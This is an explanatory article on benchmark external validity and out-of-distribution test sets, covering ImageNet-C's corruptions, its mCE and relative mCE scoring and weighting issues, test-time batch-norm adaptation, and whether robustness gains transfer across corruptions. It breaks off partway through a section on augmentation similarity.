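# Out-of-distribution test sets as tests of external validity: ImageNet-C, HANS and WILDS

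## What external validity means for a benchmark

An out-of-distribution test set is a collection of examples chosen to differ in a particular way from the data on which a machine learning model trained. Researchers use such sets to find out whether a model's good performance on one benchmark holds beyond that benchmark. For example, an image classifier, a program that gives each picture a label such as "goldfish" or "school bus", might label most of a set of clean photographs correctly. If researchers add the grain that a camera produces in poor light to those photographs, people still see a goldfish, but the classifier gets many more of the pictures wrong. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of what benchmark scores justify, cites sharp drops in performance under small corruptions as a reason to doubt how far results on ImageNet, the best-known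 image benchmark, extend.

The original score was correct, but it measured something narrower than its readers may have assumed. Developers usually divide their labelled data at random into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they hold back until training ends. A model that has only memorized its training examples will do badly on the held-out ones. *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning* (Anglin, 2025) gives the example of automatic essay grading. Human graders mark a set of essays, the algorithm learns from some of them, and the researchers report how well its marks agree with the human marks on the rest. Good agreement is evidence that the algorithm would also match human marks on similar essays, but by itself it isn't evidence about essays by younger students or on another subject.

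The statistics behind this are short. A test score averages a loss ℓ (say, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one) over n test examples:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

This average estimates the model's expected error, $R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, where P is the distribution the examples come from. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify the estimate: the test data are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. ImageNet has enough test images. With about 100 for each of its 1,000 classes, chance should move an accuracy of 75% by less than 0.3 percentage points in 19 test sets out of 20. But noisy photographs come from another distribution, Q, and this argument puts no limit on the error on Q. A larger test set from P would only make the estimate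 of the error on P more precise.

### Learning problems and tasks

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the ImageNet benchmark as a proxy: people take a strong score as evidence that a model can handle varied visual environments and tasks. Explaining when that inference is legitimate requires separate terms for what researchers measure and what they want to know. Liao, Taori and colleagues provided these terms in *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), after reviewing 107 survey papers on evaluation failures across machine learning.

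Freiesleben and Zezulka define a learning problem as a specific dataset of inputs and outputs together with a specific metric. ImageNet with top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first-choice label is correct, is one learning problem. Changing the metric to top-5 accuracy, which gives credit if the correct label is among the model's five guesses, creates a different learning problem even though the images are the same. The difference can matter because, as they point out, a model could answer "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer and get full credit under top-5.

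A task is an abstract problem, such as image classification. People can state it in words or formally, and it need not have one true definition. Telling dogs from cats is part of classifying animals, which is part of classifying images, and so on up to computer vision. Liao and colleagues call this arrangement a task hierarchy. Several learning problems can represent the same task. For example, ImageNet, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) all represent image classification.

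Language tasks have the same structure. In natural language inference, a model predicts whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. "A dog is asleep on the porch" implies "An animal is on the porch" but not "The porch is new". MNLI is a large dataset of such pairs. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* (Liao, Taori and Schmidt, 2022) places MNLI, with accuracy as its metric, under natural language inference, which it places under natural language understanding.

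A benchmark is a learning problem that people put forward as an indicator of progress on some task, usually with a leaderboard. The claim that it indicates progress can be false even when every number on the leaderboard is correct.

### Internal and external validity

Internal validity concerns whether a result is sound within a single learning problem. If researchers tune their own method carefully and its rival carelessly, the reported gain is not real even on that dataset. Reusing a test set can also cause problems, because people who keep picking whatever scores best on it may end up fitting its quirks. This has turned out to be less of a problem than textbooks suggest. Liao and colleagues cite studies that found little or no such overfitting on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and more than 100 Kaggle competitions, some of them after a decade of reuse.

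External validity concerns how a learning problem relates to other learning problems and to the task they all represent. A medical example shows how a model can do well on its own test set and fail elsewhere. Researchers had trained classifiers to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Most of the positive training images also showed a chest drain, a treatment for the condition, and the classifiers had learned to spot the drain. This works very well on a test set with many drains. But the patients who still need the diagnosis are the ones without a drain, and when researchers filtered out the images with drains, performance fell by over 20% on clinically relevant subsets.

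The terms internal and external validity come from the methodology of social science experiments. The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced them in 1957, and Campbell and Stanley gave them their classic wording in a discussion of research on teaching, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963). Internal validity is whether the treatment made a difference in this particular experiment. External validity concerns "to what populations, settings, treatment variables, and measurement variables" the effect generalizes. Campbell and Stanley held that an experiment without internal validity cannot be interpreted, and that the question of external validity, like that of induction, can never be completely answered. Shadish, Cook and Campbell's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (2002) later listed the two alongside statistical conclusion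 validity (whether treatment and outcome vary together) and construct validity (whether the things measured represent the concepts they stand for).

Shadish and colleagues also insist that validity is a property of inferences, never of designs or methods. Likewise, ImageNet itself has no external validity, but inferences from ImageNet results can. The inference "this model is better at ImageNet, so it will be better at CIFAR-10" may have a good deal of external validity, while "this model is 90% accurate on ImageNet, so it will be 90% accurate on my holiday photographs" has very little.

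The social scientists were asking about a cause and its effect, but an accuracy score alone involves neither. Anglin, who adapts all four of Shadish and colleagues' types of validity to machine learning, therefore takes external validity to mean whether a model keeps its predictive ability in new circumstances and across subgroups. The causal version fits best when researchers compare methods, because replacing an old method with a new one is the treatment and the gain in accuracy is the effect.

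### Two kinds of transfer

Liao and colleagues call that comparison algorithm transfer. Their example is the ResNet, an image network with added connections that let information skip over layers, which made much deeper networks trainable. ResNets beat VGG, an earlier design, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Their advantage over the baseline recurred on another learning problem, so the method transfers well from ImageNet to CIFAR-10.

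Learning problem transfer is a property of methods as a group. A scatter plot of every method's score on problem A against its score on problem B shows whether progress on A has gone along with progress on B. A single method can fail to transfer even when the field as a whole transfers well. Liao, Taori and Schmidt expect this of any method that gets its gains from quirks of one dataset.

The cloud can take three shapes. In the steady pattern, each gain on A comes with a gain on B, as when models that improved on ImageNet kept improving on CIFAR-10. In the weakening pattern, the gains on B shrink as scores on A rise. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found an example in *Are we done with ImageNet?* when they rescored models against corrected ImageNet labels. For the less accurate half of the models, accuracy on the old and new labels closely followed a line with a slope of 0.86. The relationship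 was looser among the better models, several of which matched the corrected labels more often than the original labels did.

When gains on a benchmark do not transfer to another task, a plot of models' scores on the two shows no clear trend. Liao and colleagues cite a 2021 study of CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Models first trained on ImageNet did better on the X-rays than models that were not, but models with higher ImageNet accuracy did no better than those with lower accuracy. Years of progress on ImageNet apparently did not help models classify these X-rays.

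These patterns concern the order of models and the trend among them, which can hold steady even when every model's score falls sharply. Freiesleben and Zezulka point to work by Kornblith and colleagues (2019), who applied 16 ImageNet models to other image datasets and found the ranking almost perfectly preserved. Salaudeen and Hardt ran a harsher test with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that is similar to ImageNet in size but otherwise as different as possible. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch and found the same ranking. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, concludes that rankings are the main benchmark result that carries over to other datasets, since accuracies fail to replicate even between similar ones. A stable ranking helps a researcher choose between designs, but a hospital that has already bought a model needs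 to know its error rate, which the ranking doesn't provide.

### Newer uses of the term

In recent work on validity, Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish between extrapolation, the step from one benchmark to other benchmarks, and conceptualization, the step from benchmarks to the task itself. Out-of-distribution test sets provide some of the measurements that extrapolation mostly relies on. Conceptualization depends mostly on argument. For example, adding more test images cannot settle whether giving each picture a single label fairly represents what it means to classify it.

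*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies a related idea to 56 AI benchmarks by comparing how they rank models. Two benchmarks should rank models alike if and only if they measure the same concept. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the ranking by accuracy resembled the rankings from reasoning benchmarks more than those from other bias benchmarks. Strong transfer can therefore be unwelcome, since here it suggests that a benchmark meant to measure bias partly measures reasoning.

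For AI agents, which carry out long jobs with software tools, the conditions of the test matter as much as its contents. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives examples of test results that understate and overstate what agents can do. In one set of cybersecurity evaluations, performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the agents could use, up to 50 million, so a test with a low token limit understates what a well-funded attacker could do. On SWE-Bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, the evaluator METR found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the passing solutions.

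A more basic difficulty with large language models is that outsiders may not know what they were trained on. An ImageNet classifier's training data is known, so researchers can say which photographs lie outside it. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of 257 papers, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard observe that when developers do not disclose their training text, outsiders struggle to establish whether a model has already seen the test. Outsiders also cannot say with much confidence that an example is out-of-distribution. Meanwhile, benchmark scores are becoming more consequential. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues expect benchmarks to be central to how the EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models as posing systemic risk.

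### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in testing. One can write the probability of an input x with label y as

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

where P(x) says how common each input is and P(y | x) is the labelling rule. In covariate shift, P(x) changes and the rule stays put. Noisy photographs are an example, since a grainy goldfish is still a goldfish. A perfect classifier would remain perfect, and one can fairly hold the errors against the model.

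If the rule itself changes, the same input has a new right answer. The relabelling of ImageNet changed the right answer for some photographs without changing the images, so a model that still predicted the old labels lost points on them. Low scores after such a change are weak evidence about robustness. In practice, a change in the inputs can be hard to separate from a change in the rule. Heavy enough noise destroys the evidence that the label depends on, and then no rule can recover the goldfish. A hospital where pneumonia is twice as common may have scans that look much like any other hospital's, but the same faint shadow is more likely to mean pneumonia there, so a change of patients can change the rule as well.

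Shifts can also be synthetic or natural. Researchers make a synthetic shift by altering existing test examples, which lets them change one thing at a time, set its strength and compare each picture with its clean original. They get a natural shift by collecting new, unaltered examples. These are closer to the data a model will be used on, but lighting, camera, subject and labelling habits may all vary at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused a drop in performance.

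Liao and colleagues name three families of out-of-distribution test sets and place them all close to the original learning problem in the task hierarchy. Corruption sets, such as ImageNet-C, apply noise, blur and similar damage to existing test images. Counterexample sets, such as HANS for natural language inference, consist of cases where a heuristic, a shortcut rule that works on most training examples, gives the wrong answer. One such heuristic is to check whether the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. Real-world shift sets, such as WILDS, draw their test data from sources not included in the training data, such as a different hospital.

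## How ImageNet-C is built and scored

ImageNet-C is the best known of the corruption sets. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it when most research on robust image classifiers concerned adversarial examples. These are images that someone has altered very slightly, in a way calculated to fool one particular classifier, so they show how a classifier does in the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know how it does on average, when pictures suffer the ordinary damage of dim light, shaky hands and file compression. They called this corruption robustness:

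$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

Here f is the classifier, D is the distribution of ordinary images x with labels y, and C is a set of corruptions, each with a probability that approximates how often it occurs in the real world. One draws a corruption c, applies it to a random image and checks whether the classifier still gives the right label. Nobody can compute this accuracy exactly because there is no complete list of real-world corruptions and their frequencies, so ImageNet-C uses 15 corruptions as a stand-in for C.

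### The images

Hendrycks and Dietterich started from the ImageNet validation set, 50,000 labelled photographs that researchers use for testing, and wrote a program for each corruption.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion (the camera moves fast), zoom (the camera moves quickly toward the object) |
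| Weather | snow, frost (ice crystals on the lens), fog, brightness (as daylight varies) |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation (small regions stretch or shrink), pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruption programs has five severity settings, which makes 75 altered copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. The damage ranges from barely noticeable to severe. Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where they could, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image. The labels stay the same, so ImageNet-C is a synthetic covariate shift, at least while enough of the object remains visible.

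Researchers should not train models on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. People cope well with distortions they have never seen, such as a new Instagram filter, and the benchmark is meant to test whether classifiers can do the same. A model trained on the 15 corruptions would get a score that overstates its robustness. Earlier experiments showed that fine-tuning a network on one kind of blur is not enough to make it robust to other kinds. Researchers may train with other distortions, such as uniform noise, along with the usual cropping and mirroring. The benchmark also provides four extra corruptions for tuning methods, one from each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation.

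The rule relies on researchers' honesty, since anyone can download the images or run the programs. A method can also follow the rule while training on corruptions closely related to those in the test. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) describe the general problem in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*. A robustness metric is an imperfect proxy, and developers can improve it at the expense of the quality it stands for. Of the 74 papers they reviewed that measured an extra property such as robustness, 62 also tried to improve the measured result.

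### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Scoring begins with the top-1 error rate E. Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, hides objects more than a change of brightness does. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, the network whose win in the 2012 ImageNet contest set off the boom in deep learning. For a classifier f and a corruption c, with severities s from 1 to 5, the corruption error is

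$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^f_c$$

Researchers usually write both as percentages. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A classifier that makes fewer mistakes on clean pictures will usually make fewer on blurred ones too, even if blur harms it just as much as it harms others. A second score therefore subtracts the clean error first, so that only the harm remains:

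$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}$$

Its average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

Corruption error and relative corruption error can rank two classifiers differently. Suppose AlexNet has a clean error of 43.5% and an average error of 80% on some corruption, while ResNet-50 has 23.9% and 64%. These numbers are close to the real ones for zoom blur. ResNet-50's corruption error is 64/80, or 80%, which is clearly better than AlexNet's 100%. But its error rose by 40.1 points and AlexNet's by only 36.5, so its relative corruption error is 40.1/36.5, or about 110%, which is worse than AlexNet's 100%.

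### What the first scores showed

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks trained only on clean ImageNet images. The last three rows below show later designs related to the ResNet.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
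| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell steadily as ImageNet accuracy rose, but relative mCE did not improve. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that over those years "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed", and that better accuracy in general explained most of the gains. Some design changes, however, did improve robustness more than their clean accuracy would suggest. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but has a lower mCE, and the large ResNeXt-101 has a much lower relative mCE than AlexNet.

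The finding about AlexNet and ResNet also depends on measuring harm by subtracting corrupted accuracy from clean accuracy, which favours weak classifiers because they have less accuracy to lose. AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% on clean images to about 21% on average over ImageNet-C, a loss of 35 points. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 39.2% for ResNet-50, a loss of 37 points from its clean 76.1%. But ResNet-50 keeps 52% of its clean accuracy, while AlexNet keeps only 37%. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) defines robustness as this ratio, which makes ResNet-50 much more robust than AlexNet.

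### How the score weights the corruptions

The definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs. The mCE instead gives each a weight of one fifteenth, so frosted glass counts as much as a change of brightness, though brightness changes affect most cameras every day and frosted glass affects few. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 57 for brightness, 66 for fog and 80 to 83 for the three kinds of noise. Its average would be about 62 for an outdoor camera exposed only to brightness changes and fog, in equal measure, and about 82 for a camera in a dark room exposed only to noise. Its mCE of 76.7 is too high for the first camera and too low for the second.

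The weights are also less equal than they look, because some corruptions are nearly the same test. Laugros and colleagues measured this by training copies of a network, each with one corruption added to its training images. Write $G_{a\to b}$ for the gain in robustness to corruption b that comes from training on corruption a. The overlap of the two is

$$O_{a,b}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{G_{a\to b}}{G_{b\to b}}+\frac{G_{b\to a}}{G_{a\to a}}\right)\right\}$$

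The overlap between two corruptions is 1 if training on either helps with the other as much as training on that one directly, and 0 if it doesn't help at all. The three noises overlapped heavily. Noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression also overlapped, since all of them damage fine texture.

The corruptions that overlap most are the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation, which make up eight of the 15. Laugros and colleagues then looked at four methods that had done well on ImageNet-C. One of them, DeepAugment, which trains on pictures distorted by another network, cut the average corruption error by 22 points on these eight and by 10 on the other seven. For ANT, which trains on noise chosen to be hard for the network, the cuts were 21 and 5. Laugros and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmark's imbalance, because researchers had used ImageNet-C as their guide and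 more than half its scores reward a method for dealing with lost texture. That is plausible, although the standard network also had more room to improve on the eight, where its error was 81, against 73 on the other seven. A follow-up, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), states that in a balanced set no corruption should overlap with the rest much more than another does.

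Severity raises a similar problem, because the formula adds up all five levels whether or not a person could still name the object. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representations of images, leaves out level 5 because the damage often obscures the object.

The choice of AlexNet also affects how much each corruption counts towards the mCE. AlexNet gets 56.5% of the pictures wrong under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise. Because a model's errors are divided by these numbers, one extra percentage point of error on brightness adds 1.6 times as much to the mCE as one on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline can be used, even one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE is the average error. But each baseline weights the corruptions differently, so scores with different baselines are not comparable. *uTHCD-C*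 (2026), a set of corrupted handwritten Tamil characters, uses a version of VGG as its reference. On that scale, MnasNet makes 1.85 times as many errors as the reference, despite more than 97% accuracy on clean characters. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the mCE to models that answer questions about images, with 49 corruptions and a different reference model. Its best score on one set of questions is 62.9, which is not comparable to ResNeXt-101's 62.2.

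The weather in ImageNet-C is simulated by computer. An algorithm draws the fog as a random pattern over a finished photograph, whereas real fog hides distant things more than near ones. Kar and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with a three-dimensional version, ImageNet-3DCC, which uses the estimated depth of each scene to make fog thicken with distance. Oei and colleagues (2026), in *RobustSpring*, extend corruption testing to models that estimate motion and depth from images. They report experiments in which robustness on their set indicated robustness in the real world, but those experiments involved other tasks, so they don't show that the same holds for the snow and frost in ImageNet-C.

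### Models that adapt to the test images

Under the standard rules, a classifier classifies each corrupted picture separately, without adapting to the others. Schneider and colleagues argue that this underestimates robustness in many uses. A car in a hailstorm records thousands of frames of the same hail, and a factory camera with a dusty lens takes pictures through the same dust all day. A model can use these pictures to adjust even though they are unlabelled.

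Their method works on batch normalization, a component of most image networks of that period. At many points in such a network, a layer takes each feature's values, subtracts their mean and rescales them by their spread, so that the next layer receives numbers in the range it expects. The means and variances come from the clean training images. Noise or blur shifts the values, the stored statistics no longer fit, and every later layer works with numbers on the wrong scale. Schneider and colleagues re-estimate the statistics from the corrupted images. With only a few images the new estimate is unreliable, so they blend it with the old one:

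$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the mean from training, $\mu_t$ is the mean over n test images, and N sets how much weight $\mu_s$ gets. The variance follows the same formula. With N = 16 and n = 8, the test images get a third of the weight. The method needs no labels and leaves the network's learned weights unchanged.

Adapting to a single image lowered the mCE of ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 71.4. Using eight images lowered it to 65.0 and using all 50,000 lowered it to 62.2, but 32 were enough for most of the gain. All 25 standard networks tested improved, typically by about 10 points. The strongest ResNet-50 of the time, which had been trained on two kinds of altered images, improved from 53.6 to 45.4. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, also found large gains from about 32 images.

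Since the learned weights did not change, the corrupted pictures must still have contained the features that the network relies on. Much of the original loss of accuracy came from values inside the network being on the wrong scale. But the gain depends on the corruption staying the same from picture to picture. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities together, adaptation reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Adaptation also did not help networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and the largest network's mCE rose from 45.7 to 47.3. The same ResNet-50 can thus have an mCE of 77 without adaptation or 62 with it, and the relevant score depends on whether its users will meet long runs of similarly corrupted pictures.

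Test-time adaptation has since become its own field, and much of the recent work concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP can classify pictures by comparing them with written class names. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran more than 20 adaptation methods in one codebase. They used only severity 5, where the unadapted model labels 25.5% of the pictures correctly, compared with 66.7% on clean ImageNet.

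Many methods barely changed that number. Tent, which adjusts the normalization layers to make the model's predictions more confident, reached 26.9%. SAR, which also filters out unreliable pictures, reached 31.6%. DeYO, which adds evidence from local patches of the image, did best at 35.0%. All three adjust normalization layers, and Huang and colleagues think this suits corruptions because noise and blur disturb the low-level statistics that those layers handle. The same three methods barely improved accuracy on other kinds of shift, and no type of method was best everywhere. Some methods greatly reduced accuracy, and with BCA it fell to 3.9% on the corrupted pictures.

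Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026), in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, attribute Tent's weak result to CLIP often being very confident when it mislabels a corrupted picture. A method that uses the model's own predictions as targets then reinforces the mistake. To steady the predictions, they added a second image network trained without any text, and gained 4.8 percentage points over the best earlier CLIP-based method they compared. Reported gains also vary with the setup. Huang and colleagues measured an improvement of 2.4 points for the TDA method, while *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 0.1 for TDA and 0.6 for its own new method.

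### ImageNet-P and smaller versions

Hendrycks and Dietterich published a second set, ImageNet-P, to test whether a classifier's answers stay stable under changes too small to matter. It contains short sequences of more than 30 frames in which, for instance, a picture slides sideways one pixel at a time or slowly grows brighter. There are ten kinds of change. The flip probability is the chance that the predicted label differs between neighbouring frames:

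$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big]$$

for m sequences of n frames with perturbation p. For noise, which has no natural order in time, they compare each frame with the clean first one. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability and averaging over the ten kinds gives the mean flip rate. ResNet-50 scores 58.0, so its answers flip a good deal less than AlexNet's. Still, when a picture slowly changes in size, the smaller ResNet-18 changes its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. The true label does not enter the formula, so a classifier that gave the same wrong answer throughout would have a perfect score.

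Models newer than the 2019 networks still have this problem. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta under nine kinds of everyday image editing, such as JPEG compression and contrast changes. The models' internal representations of the images were generally not stable under these edits, which also lowered accuracy in applications that used those representations.

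Hendrycks and Dietterich also made smaller versions, including CIFAR-10-C, which applies the corruptions to CIFAR-10's tiny images. Researchers often report CIFAR-10-C results alongside ImageNet-C results because CIFAR-10-C requires much less computation.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer networks have a much lower mCE than ResNet-50. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 19.6 for Meta's DINOv3 network, which learned from images without labels. Its developers froze the network and trained only a final linear layer on clean ImageNet. In the same test, PEcore scored 22.7, DINOv2 24.1 and SigLIP 2 30.0. A 2021 entry on the leaderboard *Domain Adaptation on ImageNet-C* scored 22, worse than DINOv3, even though that network adapted to the corrupted images during the test and DINOv3 did not.

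A score of 19.6 leaves little room for improvement. DINOv3 mislabels 11.6% of clean ImageNet pictures. Given AlexNet's errors, a model with that clean error would still have an mCE of about 15 even if it lost no accuracy under corruption. Among these models, higher clean accuracy does not always mean a lower mCE. SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv2 on clean ImageNet (89.1% against 87.3%), but its mCE is six points worse.

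Small differences between published scores deserve caution. The leaderboard lists DINOv2 at 28.2, four points worse than in the 2025 comparison, which ran the model on enlarged images. *LAION-C*, a proposed successor to ImageNet-C, points out that models trained on billions of web images have probably already seen plenty of blur and JPEG damage, so it is unclear what their low scores mean.

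## Whether gains on ImageNet-C extend to other corruptions

Photos taken in daily use will have many kinds of corruption that ImageNet-C's 15 don't include. When a new training method lowers the mCE, its users hope it will help with those as well. Whether it does is a question of algorithm transfer between learning problems that differ only in how the images are corrupted.

### Training on one distortion

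Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, sorted part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories and trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on one kind of distorted picture. The networks beat human observers by a wide margin on the distortions they had trained on. On other distortions, the training helped slightly in a few cases and hurt in others. To people, salt-and-pepper noise (random pixels turned black or white) looks much like uniform noise (each pixel shifted by a random amount), but a network trained on the first performed at chance level on the second.

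Training on many distortions at once did not make networks robust to a noise left out of training. When Geirhos and colleagues left out only one of the two noises, accuracy on that noise was between 11% and 14%. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise gets more than 70%.

Results for blur were more mixed. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) took a VGG network trained on sharp images and briefly fine-tuned it on a mix of sharp and blurred ones. The table gives the network's top-5 accuracy in percent.

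| Test pictures | No blur in training | Trained on strong defocus | Trained on camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 91.0 | 90.6 |
| Strong defocus | 61.0 | 87.9 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 79.6 | 88.8 |
| Straight-line motion | 83.3 | 80.6 | 88.5 |

Training on camera shake helped with all three blurs, while training on defocus helped with camera shake but slightly hurt performance on straight-line motion. Camera shake likely helped more widely because the simulated shake followed many random paths, some of which resemble the other blurs, whereas defocus smears a picture equally in all directions.

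### Trade-offs between coarse and fine detail

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, proposed an explanation for why training on one corruption can make a network worse at another. One can write any image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry the broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. For a picture X and its corrupted version C(X), Yin and colleagues measured how much of the change lies in the fine detail:

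$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

where H is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. The share is relatively high for noise and for many blurs, and low for fog and reduced contrast.

Networks can use both broad areas of colour and fine detail to classify images. ImageNet models still labelled over 30% of pictures correctly when a filter left only the broad areas of colour, and about 50% when it left only fine detail that people can barely see. Yin and colleagues argue that training on noise makes a network ignore fine detail and rely on the broad areas, so it should do better on noise and blur but worse on fog.

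Their results mostly fit. Training a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise raised its accuracy on that noise in ImageNet-C from 45% to 70%, and on frosted glass from 42% to 52%. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 47% on fog and from 44% to 36% on contrast. Gains and losses nearly cancelled across the nine non-noise corruptions they tested, with average accuracy rising from 53.5% to 53.7%.

Frequency alone cannot explain whether gains extend to other corruptions, though. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on artificial noise that had the same strength as fog at every frequency. On the heaviest fog in CIFAR-10-C, its accuracy was 46%, against 74% for a network with ordinary training. They suggest that low frequencies are harder to ignore because natural pictures carry most of their content there.

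Training on one corruption can help with others, at least on average, but the details of the training also matter. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) started from a trained ResNet-50, tuned the strength of the Gaussian noise and left half of each training batch clean. Accuracy on the 12 ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, and accuracy on clean images barely fell. They point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger noise.

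Training on more varied images did better still. Yin and colleagues tried AutoAugment, a set of image alterations chosen by automated search to improve accuracy on clean images. Even without its brightness and contrast changes, which also appear in the test, it raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 86%. They also repeated the leave-one-out experiment on CIFAR-10-C, training on all the available corruptions except the one being tested. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54% to 90%, but the training still included two other types of noise, so impulse noise was not very different from the corruptions in training.

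### Measuring similarity to the test

The ImageNet-C rules still allow training on corruptions similar to the 15 in the test. AugMix, for example, trains on blends of randomly altered copies of each picture. One of its alterations is posterizing, which reduces the number of colour levels, and Rusak and colleagues noticed that the result looks like JPEG compression.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, examined how much such resemblances matter. They first trained networks on CIFAR-10, each with one type of alteration, and tested them on motion blur. Shifting, shearing or rotating the training pictures helped a great deal, but changing their colours didn't. The training method overlaid altered copies of a picture, and several overlaid, shifted copies of a dog look much like a dog in motion.

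To measure similarity, they needed a way to compare alterations rather than pictures. They took a network with ordinary training and used the numbers in its last hidden layer, just before it chooses a label, as a description of each picture. An alteration t then has the description

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_S}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the network's description of picture x, and $D_S$ is a random sample of 100 pictures. The formula gives the average change that t makes to the description. Two alterations are similar if they change the description in a similar way, even if their programs have nothing in common.

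An augmentation scheme is a recipe for randomly altering training pictures. The obvious way to compare one with a corruption is to take the distance between their averages:

$$d_{\mathrm{mean}}=\|\bar f_{\mathrm{scheme}}-\bar f_{\mathrm{corruption}}\|$$

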